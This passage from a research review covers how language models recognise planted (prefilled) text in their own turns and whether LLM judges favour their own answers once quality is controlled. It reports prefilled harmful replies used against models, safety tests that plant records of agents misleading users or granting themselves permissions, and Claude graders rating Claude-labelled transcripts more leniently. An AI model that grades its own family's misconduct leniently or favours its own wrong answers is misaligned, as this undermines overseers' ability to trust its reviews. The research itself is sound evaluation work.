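A model can also compare a reply with what it was about to say. G. and Lindsey gave Llama eight open-ended requests, such as thinking of a food and explaining why it is interesting, and sampled 50 replies to each. The post-trained model repeated the same topic across replies much more often than the base model did, so its topic was largely settled before it wrote the first word. The view that a model playing 20 questions doesn't choose an answer in advance may therefore fit base models better than post-trained ones.

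They then started the reply with words about a particular topic, such as "Haggis is". For all eight topics, the post-trained model's entropy over roughly the next 300 tokens was higher when these words followed the open request than when they followed a request to describe that topic. The base model showed the opposite pattern, probably because the opening words narrowed down the open request.

In a separate test, G. and Lindsey told Llama that there was a 50% chance that someone else had written the start of its reply. After replying, Llama had to say whether someone else had written it. To see what this judgment depended on, they replaced the cached activations for the user's message with those from a different request.

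In one version, Llama had chosen a food freely and correctly reported that no text had been planted. When the researchers swapped in the activations from the request about haggis, Llama wrongly reported planted text. This worked in all eight topics, but only when the swap came at the right moment. In the reverse version, the researchers planted "Haggis is" after the open request, and Llama detected it. Swapping in the activations from the haggis request made the planted words seem intended to Llama. In the five topics tested this way, the probability of a "prefilled" verdict was between 0.56 and 0.99 before the swap. Afterward, it was below 0.01 in four topics and 0.16 in the fifth.

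The swap worked even when Llama had already finished its answer, so Llama seems to make the comparison only when it has to give a verdict. G. and Lindsey also split the change made by the swap into the part along the directions for entropy and surprise, which didn't affect the verdict, and the rest, which reproduced the full effect. Llama's reports about planted text therefore depend on a different mechanism from the one that links surprise to entropy.

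G. and Lindsey interpret the cached activations as a stored intention, but the activations also contain the user's request. After the swap, Llama may in effect be reading a request to describe haggis and detecting that its answer is about pizza. The experiment therefore can't show whether Llama compares its answer with its own intention or with the user's question.

In an experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence and asked what word came to mind. Lindsey left this request intact but planted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's reply. Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that, and models usually called it an accident.

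Lindsey then reran the conversation and added a pattern for the concept of bread to the activations on the original sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 now often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Adding an unrelated concept, or adding the bread pattern after the planted word, didn't have the same effect. In a separate check, the model could still copy out the sentence while the pattern was active, so the change hadn't simply overwritten what it read. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in the other Claude models.

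The model therefore seems to use activations from before the reply when it judges whether it meant a word. Those activations are better evidence of what the model intended to write than of what it wrote. A model might deny having meant an unlikely word that it did sample, or accept a planted word that it was about to write anyway.

The effect of entropy may also depend on the question. Entropy didn't affect the verdicts on planted openings, but it can influence whether a model claims text shown outside its original conversation. When G. asked Llama whether it had written a summary shown this way, steering along an entropy-related direction lowered the probability that Llama claimed it from about 0.99 to 0.05. Most of this effect came from the tokens before the summary.

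### Asking models about planted text

A model may deny intending planted text because of what the text says. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) planted the start of a harmful reply in ten open models and then asked Lindsey's question about whether the reply was intended. When the planted words had changed whether a model refused, the models still said they had intended an average of 25.3% of the replies.

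Nguyen and colleagues measured recognition by how much more often a model claimed ordinary replies as its own than planted ones. The largest difference was 74.1 percentage points, in Qwen3-14B. Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters showed little or no recognition. When models denied writing a reply, they mostly cited safety, their policies or a lack of intent. Removing the direction in the activations that controls refusal brought the difference close to zero in all six models tested, although removing random directions also reduced it in some of them.

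The models differed more clearly when the planted text was harmless. Two Qwen3 models no longer distinguished it from their ordinary replies, so their apparent recognition had depended on harmful content. Two Gemma 3 models distinguished harmless planted text at least as well as harmful planted text. The answers also depended on the wording of the question. The larger Qwen3 models denied intending many of the planted replies, but almost always answered no when asked whether anyone had tampered with them.

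Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided harmful content by asking models about everyday preferences, such as whether they prefer indie games or blockbusters. They tested eight models, including three Claude 4.5 models and two Gemini models, and kept only questions that a model answered the same way in all seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the option the model had not chosen. This text appeared as reasoning, as the opening of an answer or as a complete earlier turn.

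The researchers then asked the model whether any of its earlier text had been inserted. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.5 answered yes. In the last column, the inserted text imitated five of the model's normal replies.

| What the researchers planted | Ordinary planted text flagged | Imitation of normal replies flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning | 34% | 6% |
| Opening of the answer | 35% | 0% |
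| Complete earlier turn | 9% | 0% |

Opus 4.5 never flagged a reply it had written itself. Its average accuracy across planted and genuine text was about 55% to 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. Sonnet 4.5 flagged far more, including 89% of the planted reasoning, while four of the eight models flagged almost nothing.

Opus 4.5 had written the planted text in these tests itself, when told to argue for a given option, but the text was off-policy in the conversation where it was inserted. The model detected the text by noticing that it didn't fit the conversation. The experiments with altered activations also suggest that detection works this way.

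When Opus 4.5 could reason before answering, its average accuracy rose to 96% for planted reasoning and to around 70% for complete earlier turns. Accuracy also depended heavily on the question, and fell in every condition when the question didn't mention inserted text.

Style was an important cue for some models. When another model reworded the planted text without changing its argument, the odds of detection rose by a factor of 4.7 for Opus 4.5 and about 23 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but did not change for Gemini 3 Flash. Models' explanations of their verdicts are less reliable evidence. For planted reasoning, 97% of Opus 4.5's explanations cited an unusual structure, mainly a visible tag around the reasoning. But one example of its untampered replies contains the same tag, so this may not have been the real reason.

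Models often returned to their usual preference without flagging the planted earlier turn. Opus 4.5 did this in 28% of trials with a planted turn, and in another 4% it flagged the text but still went along with it. Across models, detecting the planted text was almost unrelated to resisting its position (r = 0.08). A model that ignored the earlier text and answered from its own preference would seem to resist, so resistance doesn't require awareness that the text was planted.

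In a second dataset, on ethics and AI safety, Opus 4.5 resisted planted reasoning in 86.8% of trials, compared with 48.7% for everyday preferences, but its detection accuracy fell to 52.7%. It usually treated the planted position as its own mistake or blamed a leading question. In one case, it said that its first response had been overthinking. The model rejected text that it treated as its own, which is hard to explain with a strong drive to agree with itself.

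In longer transcripts, how accurately models judged whether they had written the text varied with the material. With one wording of the question, Opus 4.5 was 80% accurate on coding sessions and 52% on chats, while GPT-5.2 was 41% accurate on coding sessions and 74% on chats. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were also more likely to claim coding work as their own when it had succeeded than when it had failed. In some transcripts, the testing software had added hidden tags to GPT-5.2's messages, and Opus 4.5 cited them as evidence that it hadn't written the text.

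Wang and colleagues also replaced one assistant turn in each of 198 existing conversations and had 14 models estimate how likely it was that the turn came from a different source. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80. The models hadn't written the original turns either, so this test measures how well they can spot a turn that doesn't match the others. When the researchers only asked the models to continue the conversations, fewer than 1% of replies mentioned tampering.

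### Planted text as a stand-in for a model's own

Much of the evidence about how models treat their earlier words comes from text that researchers planted, including the wrong answers used by Tsui, the false claims in the copying experiment by Chen and colleagues, and the false totals used by Sinha and colleagues. If models treat planted text as someone else's, these experiments may underestimate how consistent models are with what they wrote themselves.

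In an invented example, a model keeps 80% of the errors it takes to be its own and 40% of those it takes to be planted. If it recognises 35% of planted errors in an experiment, it will keep 0.65 × 80 + 0.35 × 40 = 66% of the planted errors, 14 percentage points fewer than if it had taken them all to be its own. Researchers can't correct for this by asking the model which texts were planted, because its answers don't reliably predict how it behaves.

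Changing only the role label on a text can also change how well the text fits the model's predictions. For example, "The answer is 3." is probably less surprising as a user's guess at 1 + 1 than as the assistant's answer. The measured effect of the label may therefore be partly an effect of surprise.

The self-correction blind spot is still a valid finding about conversational role, but it may be larger or smaller for errors that a model makes itself. One possible reason the rating bias is weaker on other models' patches is that those patches fit the rater's predictions poorly.

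Safety tests face the same problem. Developers sometimes plant a record of misconduct in a model's earlier turns to see whether it continues the misconduct. In one such test, Opus 4.5 classified 88% of the records as not its own. If a model stops because it detects that the record was planted, it might still continue misconduct that it had started itself. The researchers couldn't measure how often the models mistake their own records for planted ones, because they had no genuine records of the tested models behaving this badly.

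Models detect planted text less often when it imitates their normal replies, but the text may still conflict with what the model was about to say. A fairer comparison would use errors that the models made themselves, matched on how surprising they are to the model reading them and how often it corrects them when they appear in a user's message.

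## Whether judge models favour their own answers once quality is counted

Judge models usually compare finished answers outside the conversations they came from. The judge wrote some of these answers itself, so tests of self-preference avoid the problem of planted text. But a strong model's answers may also be better than the others, so a model that gives its own answers the highest scores could be either biased or accurate.

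### Splitting a score gap into quality and bias

Suppose a judge model scores its own answers and another model's from 1 to 10, and people score the same answers. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Who gave the scores | Judge's own answers | Other model's answers | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge | 8.6 | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| Human raters | 7.7 | 7.0 | 0.7 |
| Judge minus human raters | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

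The judge scores its own answers 1.2 points higher than the other model's. Human raters also score them higher, but only by 0.7 points, which leaves 0.5 points of possible self-preference. Comparing the judge's scores with the human raters' on the judge's own answers alone would give 0.9 points, which is too high because the judge also scores the other model's answers 0.4 points higher than they do.

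The calculation treats the human scores as the true quality. If the judge rates long answers higher than people do, and its own answers are long, its preference for length will look like self-preference.

### Subtracting reference judgements

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, had each judge model choose between its own answer and another model's. Three other models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) judged the same pairs, and their majority vote served as the reference. The paper's DBG score is how often the judge picks its own answers, minus how often the majority vote picks them.

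In the theory behind the score, δ is the difference in quality between the two answers and b is the judge's bias towards its own. The DBG score is then the average of

σ(δ + b) − σ(δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

If the bias b is 0.5 and the answers are equally good, the judge picks its own 62% of the time instead of 50%, a DBG score of 12 points. If the judge's own answers are much better (δ = 3), the same bias raises its win rate only from 95% to 97%. A low score can therefore mean either that the judge has little bias or that the two models' answers differ greatly in quality.

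On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct slightly underrated its own answers. It gave them a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, compared with a reference win rate of 54.5%. Two reasoning models overrated their own answers against the same opponent. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B gave itself 53.8%, compared with a reference of 49.0%, and QwQ-32B gave itself 93.0%, compared with a reference of 92.4%. QwQ-32B's smaller excess is weak evidence that it judges fairly, because its excess could have been at most 7.6 points.

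The smallest models had the highest scores. Against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the DBG score was 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and 2.1 points for the 14B version. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased. But a model that can't judge and picks at random will have a self-assigned win rate of 50%. If its win rate under the reference is about 8%, its DBG score will be 42 points even though it has no preference for its own text.

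The score also depends on the reference models. In a check with 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models, the larger model won 66% of the time according to the reference models and 63% according to human annotators. The reference models and the annotators agreed on the winner in only 74 pairs, so the reference models are more reliable for averages than for individual pairs.

### A regression on human ratings

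Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used a regression to separate bias from quality, with human ratings as the reference. In simplified notation, their equation for a judge j is

judge's score = a_j + β_j × human score + γ_j × own + λ × family + η + error

Here a_j is the judge's general leniency, and β_j measures how closely its scores follow the human ones. The term η accounts for differences between criteria, such as helpfulness and faithfulness. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so γ_j is the judge's self-bias. "Family" is 1 if a different model from the same family wrote it, such as an older Claude model when a Claude model is judging, so λ is the family bias.

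In the researchers' example, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25, with no leniency or family bias. If people rate two answers at 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.65 to the one it wrote and 0.40 to the one it didn't.

Nine models answered 596 prompts and rated all the answers. Three trained annotators also rated each answer. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores than the human ratings justified. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-bias. Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers, mainly by scoring them too low for faithfulness.

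The GPT and Claude judges also favoured their own families. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, raised the scores of both older Claude models. The Llama and Mistral judges did not favour their families. A developer who avoids self-grading by choosing a different judge from the same family may therefore remove only part of the bias.

The biases were small, but the models' scores were also close together. Average scores mostly fell between 0.90 and 1.0, and a bias of about 0.02 was as large as the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it could change which of the two a judge ranks first.

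Noise in the human ratings could inflate these estimates. If the ratings miss some of the real difference in quality, a good judge will score better answers higher than the ratings predict, and the regression will count this as self-bias if the judge also writes the best answers. Agreement between the three annotators, corrected for chance, was low (Krippendorff's α averaged 0.28), although all three gave the same rating 81% of the time. The main pattern held when Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human ratings with those of models from other families, controlled for length or removed the two weakest models. Noise also can't easily explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured the weaker Claude models.

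### Problems with checkable answers

Researchers can check the quality of answers to maths problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks without human raters. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 Qwen, Llama and Gemma models compare their own answers with those of seven other models. They looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct, and showed each pair in both orders.

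Models that were better at solving problems were also better judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 on the three kinds of task. They also picked their own answers more often, but the ones they picked were usually correct. On MATH500, a set of competition maths problems, the largest Qwen2.5 model was correct in 96.6% of the cases where it picked its own answer.

When its own answer was wrong and the other was right, Qwen2.5-72B still preferred its own 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% of the time on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions. Weaker models did this less often, so stronger models seem to be more biased when they are wrong.

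The two findings are compatible because a strong model is rarely wrong. Suppose its answer is the correct one in 95 of 100 pairs, and it votes for itself in 94 of those 95 and in four of the other five. Then 96% of its votes for itself are correct (94 of 98), but it also votes for itself in 80% of the pairs where it is wrong. A developer who uses the model to catch errors in its own work will care about the second figure.

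Reasoning before the verdict made judge models favour their own wrong answers less often. The models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on long reasoning traces did so least often.

A judge may defend its own wrong answer because it has misunderstood the problem, and it may then prefer any answer with the same mistake, whoever wrote it. To distinguish this from self-preference, researchers also have to show the judge another model's wrong answer to the same problem.

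### A control for difficult questions

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added this control to four earlier studies, covering 16 models and nine datasets. They took cases where the judge's answer had lost to a reference answer, either because it was wrong or because neutral judges had rated it worse. They then replaced it with another model's answer that had also lost to the same reference answer. Their measure is

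P(judge votes for its own losing answer) − P(judge votes for another model's losing answer)

If a judge votes for its own wrong answer 60% of the time and for another model's wrong answer 50% of the time, self-preference can account for only 10 of the 60 percentage points. The other 50 reflect how often the judge votes for wrong answers regardless of who wrote them.

This table shows some of the results.

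| Judge | Task | Votes for its own losing answer | Difference from another model's losing answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval) | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval) | 22.3% | +11.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Competition maths (MATH500) | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 18.7% | −12.6 points |
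| Llama-3.3-70B | Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| GPT-4 | One-sentence news summaries (XSum) | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

About half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant once answer quality was counted. In 44% of the experiments, the judge showed no self-preference or favoured the other model's losing answer. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo did this on two sets of news summaries that an earlier study had used to link self-preference to self-recognition.

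On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, leaving 10.4%. The original measure counts every vote a judge casts for its own losing answer as bias, so a judge that chose at random would score 50%. Most of the 89.6% is therefore ordinary judging error rather than self-preference. The average also combines positive and negative differences, which hides large effects in some models.

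The control also changes the conclusion about model size. On MMLU, the remaining self-preference rose with each larger Qwen2.5 model, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion. On AlpacaEval, it was zero or slightly negative up to 3 billion parameters and reached 11.9 points at 32 billion. The AlpacaEval answers were released with *Beyond the Surface*, where the smallest model had looked by far the most biased. That model's 49.8% in the table suggests it was guessing.

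The DBG score covers all pairs, including those where the judge's own answer was better. A strong model that rarely gives the worse answer can therefore have a low DBG score and still prefer its own answer in many of the cases where it is worse. These results support the claim that stronger models are more biased when they are wrong, but the difference is much smaller than the 86% for Qwen2.5-72B suggests. That model's 20-point difference on MATH500 is also based on only 20 problems.

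One objection to the control is that two losing answers may not be equally bad. A strong judge's wrong solution may contain one subtle error while a weaker model's makes no sense, which would give the judge good reason to prefer its own. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only models of similar accuracy, and again using only answers with the same mistake as the judge's. Both results were consistent with the main ones, though less precise. Matching answers is harder on open-ended tasks, where one answer can be worse than another in many ways.

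The researchers also found that judges were about as uncertain when voting on their own losing answers as on other models' (r = 0.85), and took this as further evidence against self-preference as the main cause. But the entropy of a vote doesn't depend on which answer it favours. A judge that picks its own answer with 70% probability and another model's with 30% has the same entropy in both cases, even though it favours itself by 40 points.

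With the control in place, asking judges to reason first no longer consistently helped, and some Qwen models favoured their own answers more. This test used ordinary chat models prompted to think step by step, not the models trained on long reasoning traces, which had shown the largest improvement.

### Choosing between equally good answers

Another way to remove the effect of quality is to compare only answers that are about equally good. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models answer 100 AlpacaEval requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other. Human experts agreed with 79.8% of these classifications in a set of cases chosen to be difficult.

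Each model then chose between its own answer and an equally good one, with the pair shown in both orders. The researchers counted a model as voting for itself only if it chose its own answer both times. They subtracted a baseline from the rate of these votes. The baseline is how often the model chose a designated answer in both orders when other models had written both answers. A judge that ignores the order of the answers should have a baseline of about 50%.

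| Judge | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 points |
| Grok-4-Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +3.5 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.1 points |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.7% | 10.8% | −10.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 points |

Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, and nine significantly favoured other models' answers. The remaining three had a net preference close to zero, but this doesn't make them fair judges. Llama-3.2-3B almost never chose the same answer when the order was swapped, so position decided nearly all its votes.

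The baseline doesn't seem able to remove general preferences for a style, although Yang, Hu and colleagues say it also does this. Either answer in a baseline pair can be the designated one, so a preference for one style raises the rate in some pairs and lowers it equally in others. The baseline corrects for inconsistency between the two orders and little else. If most judges like the way LongCat writes, LongCat will often choose its own answers for the same reason.

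Comparing LongCat's votes with other judges' votes on the same pairs would show how much of the 30.7 points is specific to LongCat. The same comparison is needed for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which may judge its own work harshly or may write in a style that GPT-5 and Gemini like more than many other judges do, including Claude itself.

The study found that more capable models weren't reliably less biased and were sometimes more biased. It calls models that can tell good answers from bad ones but favour their own "Machiavellian judges". Despite the name, the bias may not be strategic, since the votes would look the same if the models simply liked their own style. Having judges compare the answers on five separate criteria reduced the bias by an average of 31.5%.

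The mix of positive and negative results fits better with differences between models in what they write and which answers they rate highly than with a general tendency to favour their own work. In the regression, too, Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured answers from other Claude models as well as its own.

### Claude as a grader of Claude

AI developers have a particular reason to measure this bias because they use their own models to check new ones. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) included a section on self-preference in decision tasks. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test of whether Claude models grade transcripts more leniently when they believe a Claude model produced them. Anthropic relies on Claude to review transcripts in its safety tests, so a lenient grader could hide misconduct by a related model.

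The transcripts showed an AI agent at work. In some of them, the agent did something unacceptable, such as misleading the user or giving itself more permissions. The prompt named either Claude or another company's model as the agent, and the grader then rated how safe the behaviour was on a ten-point scale. All the transcripts actually came from a small Claude model that wasn't one of the graders.

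Claude Haiku 4.5 gave measurably better ratings to transcripts labelled as Claude's, especially when the system prompt reminded it that it was Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so less strongly, in three of four versions of the test. The difference was under 0.2 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. It was under 0.1 points for an earlier version of Mythos Preview, and not significantly different from zero.

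These differences are small compared with the 0.43 points on a seven-point scale that Chae and colleagues found when they labelled a set of story elements as the judge's own. A label may matter less here because a transcript of an agent breaking rules gives the grader more evidence than it has when judging originality.

Anthropic varied only the stated author and kept the graders' own transcripts out of the test, so the results don't show how a grader treats transcripts it recognises as Claude's without being told. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 can usually recognise text by Anthropic's models, and the family bias in *Play Favorites* didn't depend on telling the judge who wrote an answer. A grader that ignores the name "Claude" in the prompt could still be lenient towards a transcript that reads like its own work.

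## Why judge models favour their own answers: familiarity, recognition and names

Some judge models still favour their own answers after researchers account for quality. A judge may favour its own writing because it recognises it. It may also favour any text it finds easy to predict, which its own text usually is. Or it may respond to a name, if the prompt identifies the judge or the model that wrote an answer. Only recognition would make this a preference for the judge's own writing as such, because others can also write text the judge finds predictable, and the names in a prompt can be false.

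### Recognition and preference rise together

The recognition explanation goes back to *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024). They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarise news articles from two datasets, XSUM (BBC stories with one-sentence summaries) and CNN/Daily Mail. They then showed each model its own summary next to one by another model or a person, and asked in one prompt which summary it had written and in another which it preferred. The recognition and preference scores are the average probabilities that the model gave to its own summary, so 0.5 means no tendency either way.

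GPT-4's preference score for its own summaries was 0.71 on XSUM and 0.91 on CNN/Daily Mail. It seems to have overrated them, since human annotators chose them over GPT-3.5's in 57% of comparisons and over Llama 2's in 63%. But its scores also include comparisons with human-written summaries, where it favoured its own most strongly. When Roytburg and colleagues looked only at losing summaries from these datasets, GPT-4 favoured other models' summaries over its own.

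Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on pairs of summaries to change how well the models recognised their own text. As controls, they also trained the models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels. The table shows GPT-3.5's scores on the dataset it was trained on.

| Dataset | Training | Recognition score | Preference score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
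| XSUM | None | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| XSUM | Recognition, 10 examples | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| XSUM | Recognition, 500 examples | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | None | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Recognition, 500 examples | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Picking the longer summary | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Picking the one with more vowels | 0.18 | 0.17 |

The two scores rise together almost linearly. Training on one dataset also raised both scores on the other. The control models fall on the same line, which Panickssery and colleagues take as evidence that the link isn't a side effect of recognition training.

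The controls also suggest a different explanation. A model trained to pick the longer summary may keep picking it whatever the question is. If GPT-3.5's summaries are usually shorter, its recognition and preference scores will then fall together, although the training had nothing to do with authorship. Recognition training could work the same way, because the prompts for the two questions are nearly identical and the answer to each is just "1" or "2". After 500 examples of picking its own summary, a model may pick it in answer to almost any question about the pair. The scores would then match even if recognition had no effect on preference.

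Panickssery and colleagues ruled out one alternative, that training had made the models' summaries better and therefore easier to recognise. The fine-tuned models' summaries got an average preference score of 0.46 against the originals, so they were no better. But this doesn't rule out a habit that affects both recognition and preference answers, and the researchers acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove a cause. Llama 2's results were also erratic. Recognition training on 500 XSUM examples lowered its recognition score on that dataset from 0.51 to 0.45, while training it to answer at random raised its preference score from 0.51 to 0.65.

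Even before training, GPT-3.5 tended to prefer the summaries it claimed as its own (Kendall's τ = 0.41 on XSUM). It could have claimed those summaries because it preferred them, since Davidson and colleagues found that models tend to claim the better answer. St. Amand and colleagues raised a model's ranking of Qwen's texts by training it to claim them as its own, but this doesn't show that models without this training prefer their own texts because they recognise them.

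### Swapping the labels

Panickssery and colleagues also labelled each summary with its source, either correctly or with the two labels swapped. The table shows the preference score for the summary the model had actually written.

| Judge and dataset | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, XSUM | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4, CNN/Daily Mail | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
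| GPT-3.5, XSUM | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| GPT-3.5, CNN/Daily Mail | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Llama 2, XSUM | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Llama 2, CNN/Daily Mail | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

On XSUM, swapping the labels reversed GPT-4's preference. On CNN/Daily Mail it made little difference, perhaps because those summaries run to three or four lines and give a judge more text to assess than XSUM's single sentences. Llama 2's scores rose by about the same amount with correct and swapped labels, so it can't have been using the information in them.

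The stated author could affect the preference, as in the experiment by Chae and colleagues, but this doesn't show that the models recognise unlabelled text. If the labels gave model names, GPT-4 may also have favoured "GPT-4" because it is the name of a strong model, without treating the name as its own.

### Preferring predictable text

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges favour text with low perplexity, whoever wrote it. They had eight models judge pairs of replies from Chatbot Arena and compared the verdicts with people's votes. Their measure of bias is

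P(judge picks its own reply | people prefer it) − P(judge picks the other reply | people prefer the other)

GPT-4 had the largest bias. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its reply but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one, a difference of 52 percentage points.

The researchers then calculated how predictable each reply was to six open models. Four of the six favoured the more predictable reply more strongly than people did. When the difference in perplexity was the same, these four picked their own replies about as often as they picked other models'.

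An invented rule shows how this could produce self-preference. Suppose two replies are equally good, and a judge picks its own with probability

P_other / (P_own + P_other)

where P_own and P_other are the perplexities of the two replies. If its own reply has a perplexity of 3 and the other 5, the judge picks its own 62.5% of the time. It would favour a third model's reply just as often if that reply also had a perplexity of 3. The judge's own replies win more often only because they tend to be more predictable to it.

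Wataoka and colleagues couldn't test this explanation on GPT-4, the model with the largest bias, because they couldn't get its perplexities. Predictability also doesn't always lead to self-preference. The OpenAssistant model, one of the four that fit the pattern, favoured predictable replies, and its own replies were more predictable to it, yet it slightly underrated them overall.

Perplexity also leaves much of a judge's choice unexplained in other settings. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) studied a judge choosing between answers in different languages and found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between its preference and the difference in log perplexity. The judge still favoured English answers over Chinese ones with the difference in perplexity held fixed.

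Familiarity might also explain why some judges favour related models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies this family preference using judges that never score their own outputs. It cites earlier evidence that judges favour models that behave like them.

Recognition and familiarity are hard to separate because a model may use predictability as a clue to authorship. In G.'s persona experiment, low entropy helped predict which summaries a character would claim as its own. Comparing texts of equal perplexity may therefore remove some of the evidence a model uses to recognise its own writing.

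### Self-preference on a checklist

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested for self-preference in judges that check an answer against a rubric, a list of yes/no criteria. They used 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, GPT and Claude families as both writers and judges. A program could check every criterion in IFEval, which has instructions such as "no commas", and in LiveCodeBench, which has programming problems with tests. HealthBench has criteria for medical chats, many of which are subjective, so the researchers used a majority vote of five judges as the reference.

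Their main measure counts only criteria that an answer fails:

ratio = (share of failed criteria the judge passes in its own answers) / (average share it passes in unrelated models' answers)

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The comparison leaves out models from the judge's own family. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5's code failed 337 tests, and GPT-5 wrongly judged that it would pass 128 of them, or 38%. When GPT-5 judged unrelated models' code, it made this mistake on an average of 1.9% of failed tests, so its ratio was about 20.

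Eight of the 12 judges had a ratio significantly above 1 on LiveCodeBench, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.78. On IFEval, 11 judges had a ratio above 1, but the difference was significant for only two. On HealthBench, the ratios ranged from 0.71 for Llama 4 Maverick to 1.54 for GPT-5. GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 more points out of 100 on HealthBench than its average leniency towards all the models would explain, which is enough to change a close ranking.

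Clear criteria therefore don't remove the bias, though on IFEval it was weaker when judges used a rubric than when they compared two answers directly. Pombal and colleagues suggest that a direct comparison may help a judge identify its own answer. More reasoning didn't reduce the bias on IFEval. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio rose from 0.98 with default settings to 1.63 with high reasoning effort, although its accuracy improved.

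GPT-5's ratio of 20 overstates its self-preference, because strong models' mistakes are harder to spot. A majority vote of five judges, only one of them GPT-5, wrongly passed GPT-5's failed tests 4.2 times as often as those of unrelated models. To control for difficulty, Pombal and colleagues also compared GPT-5 with one strong model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. The ratios were lower but still ranged from 5.5 to 12.3.

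However, two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, so GPT-5 may still be misreading the problem in the same way when it judges its own code as when it wrote it. An Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the recognition paper, *llm evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, points out that a person marking their own earlier answer would do the same, even without knowing whose it was.

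A result for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, also suggests that recognition isn't the cause. Its ratio on LiveCodeBench was 6.0 for its own code and 9.0 for code from GPT-5, another OpenAI model. It was therefore more lenient towards GPT-5's code than its own, perhaps because GPT-5's mistakes were subtler or because the two models misread problems in similar ways.

### Matching length and perplexity

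Pombal and colleagues then tested three possible causes separately. Self-preference grew with output length on LiveCodeBench and HealthBench, but not on IFEval. The ratio rose from 0.90 for the shortest quarter of outputs to 5.32 for the longest on LiveCodeBench, and from 0.96 to 1.10 on HealthBench. Long outputs may be harder to check.

The tests of perplexity and recognition cover only the nine open models, not GPT-5. The table's first column of ratios compares only the most predictable quarter of outputs for each judge. The other two columns split the judge's own outputs by whether it labelled them as its own.

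| Benchmark | Most predictable quarter | Judge claimed the output | Judge didn't claim it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| HealthBench | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |

If perplexity explained everything, the first column should be close to 1. It is close to 1 on IFEval and HealthBench, which leaves little for another cause to explain. The 1.48 on LiveCodeBench is harder to explain by familiarity, although its 95% interval runs from 1.10 to 2.61. A quarter of all outputs also covers a wide range of perplexity, and a judge's own outputs may be the most predictable within it. The other three quarters can't resolve this because they contain few of the judges' own outputs.

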